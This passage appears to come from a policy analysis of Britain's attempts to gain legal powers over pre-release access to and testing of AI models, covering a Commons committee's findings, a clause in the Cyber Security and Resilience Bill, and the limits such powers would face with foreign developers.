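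The Commons committee similarly concludes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, or any action when the public testers and the company disagree about a model's safety. The second gap it lists is the lack of legal powers over access.

In October the government began to seek some powers of this kind by adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and penalise those that refuse. By her account, it could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre uses its model. She complains that ministers introduced the clause so late that Parliament had almost no time to examine it.

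Smith also warns that Britain depends on foreign models and could lose early access to them if it regulates too heavily. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law that could explain its 7 percent, but the higher EU figure is at least consistent with her warning.

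A power to demand access would have limits even if no developer left. As the committee notes, most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the US or China, beyond Britain's legal reach. If Britain had held this power in September, Anthropic might have faced a British order to hand over a model and an American request to withhold it. Britain could have restricted the model's sale, but British businesses would have lost a useful product and the testers still wouldn't have had the model.

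Parliament was still considering the bill in late November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes what seems to be the same clause as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Ministers would set much of the detail later in secondary legislation, under powers that Parliament gives them. The government plans to consult the industry on that legislation, so developers will be able to advise on the rules for inspecting and testing their own models.
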